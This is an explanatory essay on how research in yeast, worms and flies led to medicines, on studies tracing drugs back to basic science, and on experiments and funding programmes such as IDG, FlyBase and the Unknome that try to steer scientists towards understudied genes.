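Toll is another gene found by studying fly embryos, which need it to develop a distinct back and belly. In 1996 Jules Hoffmann's group in Strasbourg found that adult flies without a working Toll gene die of fungal infections. A year later Ruslan Medzhitov and Charles Janeway described a human relative that switches on immune responses. In 1998 Bruce Beutler's group found that mice that do not react to endotoxin have a fault in TLR4, a gene of the same family. These results explained how the body detects bacteria, but they have not led to a drug as clearly as the other chains of discovery did. One ingredient of the shingles vaccine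 Shingrix activates TLR4, but chemists had derived that ingredient from endotoxin before anyone knew about the receptor. Eritoran, a drug that blocks TLR4, did not reduce deaths in a large trial in severe sepsis.

In 1993 the laboratories of Victor Ambros and Gary Ruvkun showed that a worm gene called lin-4 makes no protein, only a tiny RNA that blocks another gene. This seemed peculiar to worms until 2000, when Ruvkun's laboratory reported that a second tiny worm RNA has an exact match in people. Separately, in 1998, Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and colleagues injected worms with RNA that matched a muscle gene. Single strands did very little, but double-stranded RNA silenced the gene and made the worms twitch. Thomas Tuschl's laboratory then found that short double strands silence genes in human cells too. The drug patisiran is a short double-stranded RNA that stops the liver from making a protein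 that damages the nerves of people with a rare inherited disease.

Patients got these four medicines between 20 and 45 years after the first experiment in a simple organism.

### Why the focus paid off

The simplest reason is common descent. Cells with a nucleus have to copy their DNA, divide and dispose of waste, and yeast and people inherited the machinery for this from the same ancestor. Common descent is also why the number of papers on a gene's animal counterparts predicts the number on the human gene so well.

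The other reason is that these biologists chose the organism for convenience but found the genes through random mutation. In a genetic screen, a biologist damages DNA at random in many individuals, picks out those with the defect of interest, and only then finds out which gene is broken. The biologist needs no theory about which genes matter, and it makes no difference whether anyone has written about them. If each gene collects $m$ mutations on average, the screen misses a fraction of about $e^{-m}$ of genes, which is about 37% when $m = 1$ and 5% when $m = 3$.

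Two genes in Horvitz's collection, egl-1 and egl-9, are named for the egg-laying defects that their mutations cause in worms. The first encodes a protein that triggers cell death. The second encodes the worm's version of the enzyme human cells use to sense oxygen, as Epstein and colleagues reported in 2001. Someone looking for either protein would have had no reason to study how worms lay eggs.

But screens favour long genes, which collect more mutations than short ones, a problem that genome-wide association studies share. Screens also miss any gene whose job another gene can take over. Simple organisms have lost part of their advantage now that scientists can run CRISPR screens in human cells, though scientists still tend to write up the well-known hits.

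### Replacing yeast genes with human ones

In 2015 biologists at the University of Texas at Austin tested how often human genes can still replace their yeast counterparts. They chose essential yeast genes with exactly one human counterpart. In each strain they removed the yeast gene, turned it down or made it fail by warming the cells, then checked whether the human gene kept the yeast growing. It did for 176 of 414 genes, or 43%, and adding previously published results raised this to 47%.

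The similarity between a human gene and its yeast counterpart was a poor guide to whether the human gene would work in yeast, except when the two were very similar or very different. The process the gene belonged to mattered more. Human genes could replace 17 of the 19 tested yeast genes involved in making sterols, the family of molecules that includes cholesterol, but none worked for two groups of proteins that start the copying of DNA. For the proteasome, a protein complex that breaks down unwanted proteins, 21 of 28 human parts worked in yeast, and the failures clustered among parts that touch each other. Changing a single amino acid made one of the failed parts work.

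The proteasome result suggests that some human proteins failed because they did not fit the neighbouring yeast proteins, even though they do the same job in people. *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution*, a review from the same group, makes this point about the failures in general. If so, 47% underestimates how many of these genes have kept their function. But it would be far too high as an estimate of how much of human biology yeast can stand in for, because the test covered only genes that yeast cannot live without, and most of our 20,000 genes have no yeast counterpart. *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs reveals functional divergence* extended the test to yeast genes with two or more human counterparts, where the human version that has changed least is usually the one that works.

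*From beer to breadboards* describes a 1985 experiment in which yeast without its own RAS genes could germinate after receiving a partly mammalian RAS gene. Biologists therefore knew early on that RAS proteins function similarly in yeast and mammals, but this did not make KRAS any easier to target with drugs.

### Where simple organisms fail

Biologists cannot find the genes behind a disease in an organism that lacks the affected organ. Yeast, worms and flies have no coronary arteries that could clog. They also have no T cells, so nobody could have discovered checkpoint drugs in them. Psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia largely from what people say, so a worm with 302 nerve cells can show few signs of it. Human genes that arose recently in evolution have no counterparts in these organisms for researchers to disable.

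A pathway shared by worms and humans can still differ at an important step. In human cells, BCL-2 stops the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, from leaking a protein called cytochrome c. Leaked cytochrome c joins Apaf-1 and starts the process that kills the cell. According to *Live or death in cells*, biologists have not detected this leak in worms or flies. The pathway's genes carried over from worm to human, but a chemist who relied on the worm alone would have misunderstood how BCL-2 protects a human cell.

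### Tracing backwards systematically

These chains were all chosen after they had succeeded. A better test would be to choose medicines by a rule and then trace where they came from.

In 1966, the US Department of Defense traced the research behind its weapons in a study called Project Hindsight, and concluded that university research had contributed very little. Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps worried that officials would apply the lesson to medicine, and in 1976 they published their own study tracing the research behind medical advances. According to *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), they asked 40 physicians to name the great advances in heart and lung medicine, then had another 40 to 50 specialists vote for the top ten, which included heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of 144 consultants, they listed 137 bodies of knowledge that the advances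 had needed and picked 529 key articles. They classed 62% of the articles as basic research, and 41% as having had no clinical aim when they were written.

The commonly quoted 62% depends on an unusually broad definition of basic research. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if it tried to find the mechanism behind an observation, even in studies of a disease. Only 41% of the articles had no clinical aim, so at least 21% were both basic and clinically motivated, which is about a third of the basic total. Neither figure measures how much of the work used simple organisms.

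Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, called the study "unscientific", objecting that Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose the physicians, how many replied or how they counted the votes. Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science”* (2010) replied that these were minor flaws and that it should be possible to fill in the missing details, but Grant and colleagues had already tried to do so and failed.

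They tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. Surveying doctors and nurses about the main advances went fairly well, but they struggled to define which knowledge was essential to each advance. Doctors had known for some time that giving steroids before a premature birth helps the baby's lungs, but they only adopted the treatment widely after someone pooled the results of several trials. The statistics of pooling trials were therefore essential to the advance, and by that standard large parts of engineering and mathematics would be too. A strict definition gave the same path for every advance, from laboratory to animals to patients. Scientists at the Gladstone Institutes had a related difficulty when they mapped the discoveries behind several drugs and found that each path had involved thousands of people.

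Grant and colleagues then traced citations. They collected recent articles on five advances, gathered everything those articles cited, kept the most cited 5% and repeated the process until they had four generations of articles. Only 2% to 21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance. They rightly warn against reading much into this. The trace reached back about 17 years, which is too short to get from palbociclib to Hartwell. Starting from clinical articles and keeping only the most cited references probably also favoured clinical research.

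The best-known recent attempt is *Fundamental science behind today's important medicines* (2018), by Spector, Harrison and Fishman. They studied 28 drugs from 1985 to 2009 that other scientists had judged the most transformative. Kesselheim and Avorn had produced a similar list in *The most transformative drugs of the past 25 years* (2013) by surveying about 180 physicians at leading American medical centres. According to the Harvard Gazette's *For new medicines, turn to pioneers* (2018), eight in ten of the drugs could be traced to a fundamental discovery with no clear path to a medicine, and the average time from discovery to approval was 30 years. The team checked its classifications with outside experts, which partly answers Smith's objections.

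Here too, fundamental research includes much more than work on simple organisms. One of the team's main examples is ACE inhibitors, pills for high blood pressure. They trace back to the discovery of a substance in kidney extract in 1898, when most doctors thought high blood pressure was harmless. Horvitz, commenting on the study, argued that research on yeasts, worms and flies has often led to drug targets. His own career supports this, but the eight-in-ten figure doesn't measure how often it happens.

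A more basic problem is that the figure leaves out how much research of each kind people did. Suppose that a share $s$ of important drugs go back to curiosity-driven research, which received a share $f$ of the money, and that the rest go back to targeted research. The yield of curiosity-driven research per dollar, relative to targeted research, is then

$$\frac{s/(1-s)}{f/(1-f)}$$

With $s = 0.8$, curiosity-driven research did four times as well per dollar as other research if it got half the money, equally well if it got 80%, and less than half as well if it got 90%. To estimate $f$, someone would have to classify decades of old grants, and would face the same problems with definitions as Grant and colleagues did.

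Other analysts have avoided the bias towards famous drugs by including every drug. In *Public sector contribution to drug discovery and development*, Cleary, Jackson and Ledley (2021) traced NIH funding for published research related to all 356 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2019. They found that this funding supported research on 84% of the drugs and on 100% of their targets. The 100% figure is not very informative, because the NIH funds so much biology that an analyst would probably find one of its grants behind almost any protein, whether or not the drug had depended on that grant.

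A newer study found that more than half of the drugs it covered would probably not exist if the NIH's budget had been 40% smaller, according to WUSF's *After NIH grant cuts, breast cancer research at Harvard slowed* (2026). Pierre Azoulay, who co-wrote the study, says that no one can tie a particular drug to a particular grant, but that there would have been fewer drugs. Such an estimate comes closer to showing what the funding achieved than a count of drugs' origins does, though someone else might have paid for some of the lost work.

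The tracing studies are most consistent about the delay between discovery and approval. Tufts CSDD (2025), a research centre on drug development, found an average of 25 years in its own set of important drugs, close to the 30 years reported by Spector and colleagues. The public sector did most of the work behind 54% of the basic science milestones, compared with 27% for companies. A funder who judged worm research by the medicines it had produced after ten years would have stopped paying for every chain of research described here.

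None of these studies can show how often work on simple organisms leads to no medical discovery. That would require tracing the later results of a random sample of old projects on yeast, worms and flies, and of a matched sample on other subjects. A companion to Grant and colleagues' report followed research forwards from 20 years earlier, but only as a preliminary exercise.

### The databases behind the flies

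Flies are easy to study partly because curators keep track of what is known about them. FlyBase, a public database that began in 1992, records what biologists have published about every fly gene and which flies and tools are available for studying it. About 4,000 laboratories use it, as does the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. According to DNA Science, the network has helped people, typically young children, whose symptoms are so rare that they match no known diagnosis.

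In May 2025 the NIH ended all its grants to Harvard University, including one worth nearly $2 million for FlyBase, a database the federal government had supported for more than 30 years (The Transmitter, *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*). Teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge lost their shares of the same grant. In August Harvard told eight of FlyBase's staff that it would lay them off (The Transmitter, *Harvard University lays off fly database team*). A federal judge struck down the freeze on Harvard's funding in September, but The Harvard Crimson reported the following week that FlyBase had not yet received any money. By October, donations from fly biologists, the Wellcome Trust and others had funded the database for another year (FlyBase, 2025, *FlyBase Update*).

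FlyBase (2026) reported in March that its American teams had regained their funding, but that the Cambridge team, which does essential curation, had permanently lost its share because it is a foreign recipient. The Cambridge team now asks fly laboratories for yearly contributions, and FlyBase warns that without them the database will no longer be updated and will become steadily less useful. The same curators add data to the Alliance of Genome Resources, which combines FlyBase with WormBase, the equivalent for *C. elegans*, and databases for yeast, zebrafish, rats and mice. A gap in the fly records would therefore also affect biologists who start with a worm or human gene.

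## Experiments on how data and tools steer researchers

A database such as FlyBase probably draws scientists to flies, but this is hard to prove, because scientists also build databases for the animals they already study. To show that data or tools steer researchers, someone has to change what researchers know or can use and then see what they choose. Economists have done this in an online game. They have also looked for events that changed these things in real laboratories and companies, such as a change in who may use a patented mouse.

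### How a good option can end the search

Hoelzemann and colleagues explained their model in 2022 with a game for five players and five projects. Three projects pay 1, one pays 5 and one pays 10. The players know these values but not which project has which. They choose in turn and see each other's choices, but they learn what the chosen projects pay only after everyone has chosen. They then choose a second and final time. Several players can pick the same project and each earns its full value, much as several laboratories can work on one published gene.

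The five projects are worth 3.6 on average. If the players start with no data, each does best to try a project that nobody has taken, because that adds to what everyone will know in the second period. Together they try all five, find the one worth 10 and then all choose it, so the average player earns 3.6 + 10 = 13.6 over the two periods.

Now suppose everyone learns at the start which project pays 5. The other four pay 3.25 on average, so a player who tries one of them gives up 1.75 in the first period. There is a one in four chance that it pays 10, which would add 5 in the second period. The expected gain is therefore 1.25, which is less than the 1.75 given up, and it is no higher if other players explore too. All five players choose the known project twice and earn 10 each. But a discovery would help all five, so trying an unknown project is worth 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 to the group, while the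 explorer bears the whole loss and gets only a fifth of the benefit. If four players had each tried a different unknown project while the fifth took the known one, the average would have been 13.6 again.

| Project revealed at the start | Average earnings per player |
|---|---|
| None | 13.6 |
| One that pays 1 | 14.3 |
| The one that pays 5 | 10 |
| The one that pays 10 | 20 |

The data do harm only if the middling project pays enough to tempt each player away from exploring, but little enough that the group would do better if someone explored. With the other payoffs unchanged, it has to pay between 4.6 and 7. The harm also depends on the game's length. With a third period, a discovery would pay off twice, its expected value to the explorer would rise to 2.5, and at least one player would explore. Scientists on short contracts probably resemble the two-period players more than scientists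 with permanent posts do.

In this example everyone knows that a project paying 10 exists, which scientists can rarely assume. Hoelzemann and colleagues dropped that assumption in the latest version of their paper, from June 2025. In that version, each project has a 70% chance of paying 0, a 10% chance of paying 6 and a 20% chance of paying 15. Five players with no data find a project paying 15 about two times in three and earn 14.6 each on average. If they know from the start that one project pays 6, nobody explores and each earns 12.

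### The gem-hunting experiment

To test whether people behave this way, Hoelzemann and colleagues had students play the game online for money through a laboratory in Vienna in December 2024. Each group of five faced five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% chance), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%), worth, for example, 1, 6 and 11. In some rounds the players started with no data, and in others they could see what one mountain hid. The main version had 120 players and 480 rounds.

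| What players saw at the start | Unknown mountains explored | Rounds with a diamond in which someone found it | Earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| A topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| A ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| A diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Groups that saw a ruby missed the diamond more than half the time, but their earnings fell by only about 5% because a ruby is also valuable. For real research, the timing of the loss matters more than its size. Seeing the ruby raised a group's earnings by 4.8 euros in the first period and lowered them by 8.0 euros in the second, so anyone who judged the information by its early results would have thought it useful.

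The model predicts that players who see a ruby will not explore at all, but they still tried 45% of the unknown mountains. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that the least risk-averse quarter of players were about 17 percentage points more likely than the rest to pass over the ruby in the first period. A group can therefore do better than the model predicts if some of its members take bets that are poor for them personally. An earlier run with 200 students in Toronto gave a similar result. Seeing the ruby cut individual earnings by 12%, and groups that saw it found the diamond in only about half of the rounds.

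Competition weakened the effect. In one version, only the first three players to choose a mountain earned anything from it. Seeing the ruby then reduced exploration by about 20 points instead of 39, and no longer reduced earnings. In another version, only the first player earned anything, so players had to spread out, and the data made no difference to how much they explored. These two versions each had only 120 rounds, so the size of the change is uncertain. Science is probably closer to the main game, since Hoelzemann and colleagues cite a finding that projects beaten to a result get about 79% as many citations as those that came first.

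### Early leads in human genetics

Players in the game choose among five mountains, while a geneticist looking for the cause of a disease faces about 19,000 genes. Hoelzemann and colleagues use two inherited conditions, which had received similar numbers of papers, to illustrate what can go wrong. People with Tangier disease have very little HDL cholesterol in their blood. A 1982 study found a moderate link to the gene APOA1, and scientists went on to investigate it. They did not identify the real cause, mutations in the gene ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, produced only weak links. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause, the gene APC, in 1991.

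Two chosen cases prove little, so the team turned to DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence for each link between a gene and a disease. They classed links as weak, medium or strong by their scores, with the top 10% counting as strong. For each of 5,519 diseases they took the best link that scientists had found by 2000 and looked at what happened up to 2019. Diseases whose best early link was medium were 10.5 percentage points less likely to end up with a strong one than diseases with only weak links, and the first strong link came 1.7 years later. (The paper's abstract gives 16 points and its introduction 2.8 years, but its main results table has the smaller figures.)

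Some diseases may have no strong gene to find, so Hoelzemann and colleagues also compared only diseases for which scientists had found a strong link by 2019. Among these, diseases with a medium early lead still took longer to reach a strong one. They also followed diseases year by year. After scientists found a medium link, the number of new genes they investigated per paper fell by about 24% of its average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. It fell by about 35% after a strong link, when there was less reason to keep looking. This is good evidence that scientists gather around a lead once they have one.

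The harm from researchers gathering around the same lead is harder to establish. Hoelzemann and colleagues tried to isolate it using human genes that have a mouse counterpart. These genes are cheaper to study, so they enter the literature 2.6 years earlier than others. If a disease happens to have many medium-strength links to these genes, scientists are likely to find a medium-strength link first. The team treated this as a natural experiment and estimated that finding a medium-strength link first lowers the chance of finding a strong one by 60 percentage points and delays its discovery by 16 years.

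These estimates are about six and nine times as large as the simple ones, and there are reasons to distrust them. The simple comparison sets diseases with a medium lead against those with only weak leads, while the mouse-based one sets them against all other diseases. Most of those other diseases already had a strong link by 2000, so diseases with a medium lead are bound to look slow. The lottery may not be fair, since a disease with many medium genes may be one in which no single gene matters much. The score also partly measures attention. Out of a maximum of 1, it gives up to 0.1 for the number of papers and 0.2 for any evidence from rats or mice. It also uses everything published up to 2020, so a link that scores as medium may have looked better or worse to scientists in 2000.

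### Companies after a genome scan

In the game the data are always true, but companies also act on data that turn out to be wrong. *Finding Diamonds in the Rough* (Tranchero, 2023) studied how drug companies respond when a genome-wide association study (GWAS) links a gene to a disease. Nobody chooses which genes a study will flag, and companies usually learn the results only when they are published, because academics run most of the studies.

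Tranchero extracted the gene and disease from the text of each patent application to compare companies' applications before and after a genome-wide association study (GWAS). Applications for a gene-disease pair more than doubled after a GWAS reported the link, and they had not been rising beforehand. However, over a third of the applications pursued false positives, which he identified as links that later, more powerful studies did not confirm. Those applications did not lead to highly cited patents or new drugs.

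Wasting a third of applications is much better than chance. The average scan in Tranchero's data reported 14 new links, of which 12 were false, so companies that chose among them at random would have wasted about six applications in seven. Drugs with genetic support are also more likely to be approved, so the true leads were probably worth the search. Patent applications show where companies were interested but not how much they spent, and some links that later scans missed may be real.

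Companies that did not already know a gene's biology reacted more strongly to a GWAS and were more likely to follow a false lead. Tranchero counted a company as knowing the biology if it had published research on the gene before the scan, even for another disease. Companies with this knowledge filed fewer applications and aimed them at better targets. The number of a company's earlier patents or papers did not explain this. The difference seemed to depend on whether the company's scientists understood the basic biology well enough to judge if a link was plausible.

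If nobody in a company has worked on a gene, the company is badly placed to use a new finding about it, even when the finding is public and free. This makes the case for studying little-known genes a bit stronger than publication counts do.

### Access to mice and chemical probes

Unlike a finding, a tool can make many questions easier to answer without favouring one answer. Patents once restricted what academic scientists could do with some engineered mice. In the late 1990s the NIH reached agreements with the chemical company DuPont that eased these restrictions for certain strains, including mice engineered to develop cancer. In *Of Mice and Academics* (2009), the economist Fiona Murray and colleagues compared later research that built on these mice with research on engineered mice that the agreements did not cover.

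Murray and colleagues found that follow-on research increased after the NIH agreements, with much of the increase coming from scientists taking the work in new directions. The comparison with other mice makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, because it accounts for general growth in mouse research. The comparison would still mislead if the NIH had negotiated over these strains because scientists were already about to use them in new ways. More varied research is also not necessarily more valuable, and citations don't measure value.

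In *Too many roads not taken*, Edwards and colleagues (2011) similarly argue that research on a protein grows once a good chemical probe exists for it. A chemical probe is a small molecule that binds one protein selectively enough for biologists to learn what it does. They also argue that the lack of probes keeps scientists working on familiar proteins. If they are right, making probes would be a fairly cheap way to redirect attention, and some funders have programmes to make them.

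Their evidence is a correlation, and several other explanations fit it. Chemists may make probes for proteins that are already becoming popular, as Richardson and colleagues suspected of plasmids. Some proteins have a deep pocket that both a natural hormone and a probe can fill, and this pocket may have helped biologists understand them early as well as making them easy for chemists to work with. A newly discovered role in disease could also bring biologists and chemists to a protein at once. Even an increase in papers only after the probe appears would not rule out this last explanation, since a chemist may finish a probe before biologists who began at the same time can publish. Researchers could separate these explanations by listing neglected proteins that chemists expect to be able to bind, choosing half of them at random, and making probes only for those.

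### AI tools and the range of topics

Tools can also pull a whole field towards the questions they suit. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026). They trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. It found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

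Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Those who began as junior researchers became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be quicker to take up AI. Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers and still found an advantage, but they say they can't fully establish cause.

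They used another model to measure the range of topics by turning each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how wide an area each covered. The AI batches covered 4.63% less at the median. AI papers were more tightly clustered in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22% less, which suggests people were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's work.

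Hao and colleagues think the main cause is the supply of data. AI use was heaviest in areas with plenty of data and almost unrelated to a topic's earlier impact or its priority for funders. They describe this as science accelerating "under the lamp post" and worry that researchers will neglect questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science with AI and science without it, so it doesn't establish the abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study. AI papers could be closely clustered and still widen the literature as a whole by covering topics that nobody else does. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so its effect on the total range is probably small so far. Many of the AI methods are also old. Support vector machines and principal component analysis,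 two established techniques for finding patterns in data, are among the most common. The results for papers since 2023, when large language models came into wide use, are similar but preliminary.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI gets more citations and is more novel, both in how it combines existing ideas and in the objects it studies. The strength of the link depends on how scientists use AI, and work that adapts AI closely to a field's own problems does well on both new objects and citations. This can be true alongside Hao and colleagues' apparently opposite result, because each AI paper may contain something new while AI papers as a group crowd into the same areas. Hao and colleagues' data give some support to this explanation, since an AI paper and the papers that follow from it together cover 3.46% more ground than the equivalent set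 for a paper without AI.

Some AI tools are less tied to the topics that already get attention. Hoelzemann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins whether or not anyone has studied them. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, criticises companies, funders and policymakers for treating AI as a way to speed up science without asking what is slowing it down. If scientists stay on popular topics because that is what gets them hired, analysing data faster will not lead them to study other topics.

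### Whether steering attention helps

| What changed | Evidence of cause | Where attention went | Benefit or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players saw a ruby | Strong: experimenters controlled the data | To the ruby | Groups missed more diamonds |
| Scientists found a medium gene link | Fair for attention, weak for the cost | Away from new genes | Strong links came later |
| A GWAS reported a link | Fairly strong: companies could not foresee it | To the reported pairing | Some good leads, over a third false |
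| The NIH eased access to mice | Fairly strong: other mice for comparison | Into new directions | More varied research |
| Chemists made a probe | Weak: correlation | To the protein with a probe | Not measured |
| Scientists used AI | Weak: comparison of papers | To areas rich in data | More citations each, narrower as a group |

In all these studies, people moved towards whatever became easier to study or better known. The studies reached different conclusions about whether this helps, partly because they measured different outcomes. A group's earnings in a game, the later fate of a patent and the variety of follow-on research could each change without the others. The interventions also differed. Players who saw a ruby learned the value of one option, which gave them a reason to stop looking at the rest. Scientists who gained access to a mouse could run many experiments more cheaply, but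 learned nothing about which would succeed.

This difference matters for Hoelzemann and colleagues' suggestion, based on their results, that companies delay sharing intermediate findings unless there is strong evidence that a lead is highly valuable. This would have worked in Vienna because the experimenters knew which mountain hid the ruby and how often diamonds occurred. A research director with a promising result seldom knows whether anything better exists, and if nothing does, secrecy only slows everyone down. The mouse agreements also suggest that restricting access can make research less varied.

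They also suggest that governments pay for "floodlights", such as the Human Genome Project, that show a whole field at once. Tranchero's companies responded to scans of the whole genome, so this kind of data can shift money to new areas. But publications stayed just as concentrated on a few genes after the draft human genome came out. Biologists can learn from a sequence that a gene exists, but to study it they may also need a plasmid, a mutant mouse or a compound that binds its protein.

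## Funding for understudied proteins and whether attention moved

A biologist who wants to study a neglected gene often has no compound, cell line or mutant mouse to start with. Several funders and research consortia have tried to supply these tools, hoping that other scientists will then take up these genes. The NIH spent ten years and $96.5 million on one such programme, Illuminating the Druggable Genome (IDG).

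### The NIH's choice of proteins

The NIH launched IDG in 2013 and made the first awards in 2014, according to *Illuminating the Druggable Genome (IDG)*, a page from NCATS, the NIH centre that helped run the programme. Sharma (2024), the programme's coordinator, gives the final costs in *Illuminating the Druggable Genome Program* as $25.5 million for a pilot phase and $71 million for a second phase, which ended in 2023.

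The programme concentrated on kinases, ion channels and GPCRs other than smell receptors. Within these families, the NIH looked for proteins with few or no publications and no R01 grant, its standard grant for an independent research project. According to *Integrative annotation and knowledge discovery of kinase post-translational modifications and cancer-associated mutations*, a kinase counted as "dark" if it had no R01 grant and scored below 50 on one measure of its publications and below 150 on another. That rule picked out 134 kinases, while *The Kinase Chemogenomic Set (KCGS)* reports that IDG nominated 162.

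These criteria combine neglect with ease of study, since chemists already know how to drug the three families. NIH Common Fund's *Program Snapshot* defends the choice on the grounds that the families have enough understudied members and a high potential to affect health once someone links those members to diseases. Drug companies make the same argument for prudence. But the criteria don't rank proteins by importance, so a kinase with strong genetic links to disease and one with none were equally eligible. By contrast, Dunham describes the public platform of Open Targets, the partnership where he works, as covering all human genes and combining genetic and other evidence on whether each would make a good drug target.

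### What the programme produced

For the second phase, the NIH gave one research centre for each family a six-year grant and asked for methods that could handle many proteins at once instead of "one gene at a time", according to Technology Networks' *Researchers Awarded $28M for Illuminating Druggable Genome NIH Grants*. NIH Common Fund's *The Illuminating the Druggable Genome program developed resources* lists the results by family. The GPCR centre improved ways of finding and making small molecules that bind little-known receptors. The kinase centre built a method for measuring how much of each kinase a cell line or biopsy contains, and mapped which proteins are found near the understudied ones. For ion channels, IDG worked with another NIH programme that disables mouse genes one at a time, and in 2022 the two agreed to develop mice for 27 understudied channels. In total, IDG made tools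 or data for more than 100 proteins.

Its most widely used product is probably Pharos, a free website that covers all human proteins, not just the three families. The database behind it draws on more than 80 sources. Users can look up a protein's known drugs and other binding molecules, its structure, the proteins it interacts with and its target development level, the four-step scale from Tdark to Tclin. *TCRD and Pharos 2021* says the aim is to draw researchers to understudied proteins by showing how much data exists on each.

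The NIH also invited applications for small grants each year from 2018 to 2022. It made 98 awards to study more than 120 understudied proteins, and by January 2024 the work had led to more than 60 publications. The recipients included 29 new or early-career investigators, who may have the most to lose from working on an obscure gene. One group found that the kinase RIOK3 has a role in inflammation and in defence against viruses. It then worked with a company, Dermaxon, to develop RIOK3 as a target for a form of lupus that affects the skin, and they now have molecules that bind it tightly. Other recipients later won R01 grants. Sharma chose these cases because they went well, so they have the same weakness as the famous discoveries traced back to yeast and worms. The abstract for a later grant, NIH's *Illuminating the Druggable Genome Data Coordinating Center*, said that results from the small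 grants were "currently not evaluated or stored in one place" and might be lost.

### Making a compound for most proteins

The Structural Genomics Consortium, an international organisation that does open research on early drug discovery, is one of the groups behind a larger effort called Target 2035. It aims to find a probe, a molecule that changes a protein's activity, for most human proteins by 2035. This relies on the idea that research on a protein grows once it has a probe, but Edwards and colleagues found only a correlation between the two.

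*Target 2035*, an update from 2021, explains that many of the groups involved work on one protein family at a time because a laboratory that can make and test one member can adapt the method for the rest. The ReSOLUTE project took this approach with the solute carriers, proteins that move substances across membranes, and built tests for most of them along with thousands of cell lines.

*Toward target 2035* describes EUbOPEN, a European partnership of public bodies and companies that contributes to Target 2035. EUbOPEN has produced 100 chemical probes and a library of less selective compounds that covers a third of the druggable proteins. A compound that binds several proteins can still be useful if other compounds bind some of the same ones. Suppose one compound blocks kinases A and B, and another blocks B and C. If both stop a cancer cell from dividing, the most likely reason is that they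 block B. This only works if more than one compound binds each protein. The open kinase set described in *The Kinase Chemogenomic Set (KCGS)* covered 215 kinases, but 98 of them had only one useful inhibitor. The set covered only 37 of the 162 kinases that IDG had nominated as dark.

Progress is slower on protein families without a record of successful drugs. *A Target Class Ligandability Evaluation of WD40 Repeat-Containing Proteins*, which Target 2035 inspired, reports that its team purified 95 members of one such family, determined 21 structures and found at least one binding molecule for seven proteins. Records like this could show how often chemists succeed with unfamiliar proteins, but seven out of 95 isn't a success rate, because purifying a protein doesn't mean that anyone has searched for a molecule that binds it.

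### A little information about every protein

Compounds help only if someone has a reason to use them. *Understudied proteins* (Kustatscher, Collins and colleagues, 2022) proposed an Understudied Proteins Initiative that would give scientists such a reason by linking each uncharacterised protein to proteins whose function is known. If an unknown protein binds to parts of the proteasome, for example, it may help to break down other proteins. Even this limited information would give a scientist who finds the protein in an experiment a hypothesis to test and something to write about it.

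In The Scientist's *Stepping Into the Unknome*, Stoeger says he fears that "the problem is not so much a problem of biological information." His own research found that scientists neglect many genes that already have data to start from, which supports this view. If he is right, a tool such as Find My Understudied Genes, which scientists can use when choosing which genes to pursue, may help more than another database.

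### The Unknome study

In *Functional unknomics*, Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023) asked whether neglected genes are worth studying. They built a public database, the Unknome, that gives every protein a "knownness" score. The score adds up the protein's entries in the Gene Ontology, with more weight for entries with better evidence. Proteins with a common ancestor form a cluster, and the cluster takes the score of its best-known member. A human protein that nobody has studied therefore counts as known if biologists understand its counterpart in flies.

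Rocha and colleagues then chose genes that scored 1 or less, are shared by humans and flies, and occur in at least 80% of sequenced animals. This gave 629 fly genes, and an existing library had flies in which double-stranded RNA could silence 358 of them. For 162 of these genes (45%), silencing killed all or nearly all the flies. Other scientists then reported that some of the library's flies carried the inserted DNA at a site where it caused severe defects by itself. The team removed those flies, leaving 260 genes, of which 62 (24%) still looked essential. A separate screen of fly cells grown in a dish had also found 12% of the 62 to be essential, compared with 4% of the rest.

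Rocha and colleagues tested the other 198 genes for effects on fertility, wing growth, climbing speed, and survival under starvation or chemical stress. Silencing seven of them made males almost completely sterile. Because silencing can also affect the wrong gene, they disabled four of the fertility genes directly with CRISPR, which confirmed only two of the four effects. They also disabled a gene whose silencing had affected wing growth. Females without it were sterile, and their embryos grew too much nervous tissue, a sign that the well-known Notch signalling system had failed.

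The study is good evidence that the neglected genes include important ones, but weaker evidence that they matter as much as well-studied genes. Showing that would require comparing the 24% with the figure for well-studied genes that are equally widespread among animals. The study also provides little evidence about human genes with no fly counterpart, which include many of the least studied.

### Signs that attention moved

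Stoeger and colleagues published their findings in 2018. *Far away from the lamppost*, a reply from IDG researchers, pointed out that initiatives to fund risky exploratory research already existed. IDG was then too new for Stoeger and colleagues' data to test whether it was working.

In her final report, Sharma counted publications and citations for the three families from 2008 to 2022, and compared how many of the programme's proteins were at each development level in 2018 and 2023. She sensibly left out papers by people IDG had funded, because the programme's purpose was to get other people interested. Neither analysis compared the chosen proteins with similar ones outside the programme. Vidović, Waller and colleagues (2024) say in *Best practices for managing and disseminating resources and outreach* that the consortium also developed its own measures of impact. There does not appear to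 be a published evaluation with a control group for IDG or any of the other efforts.

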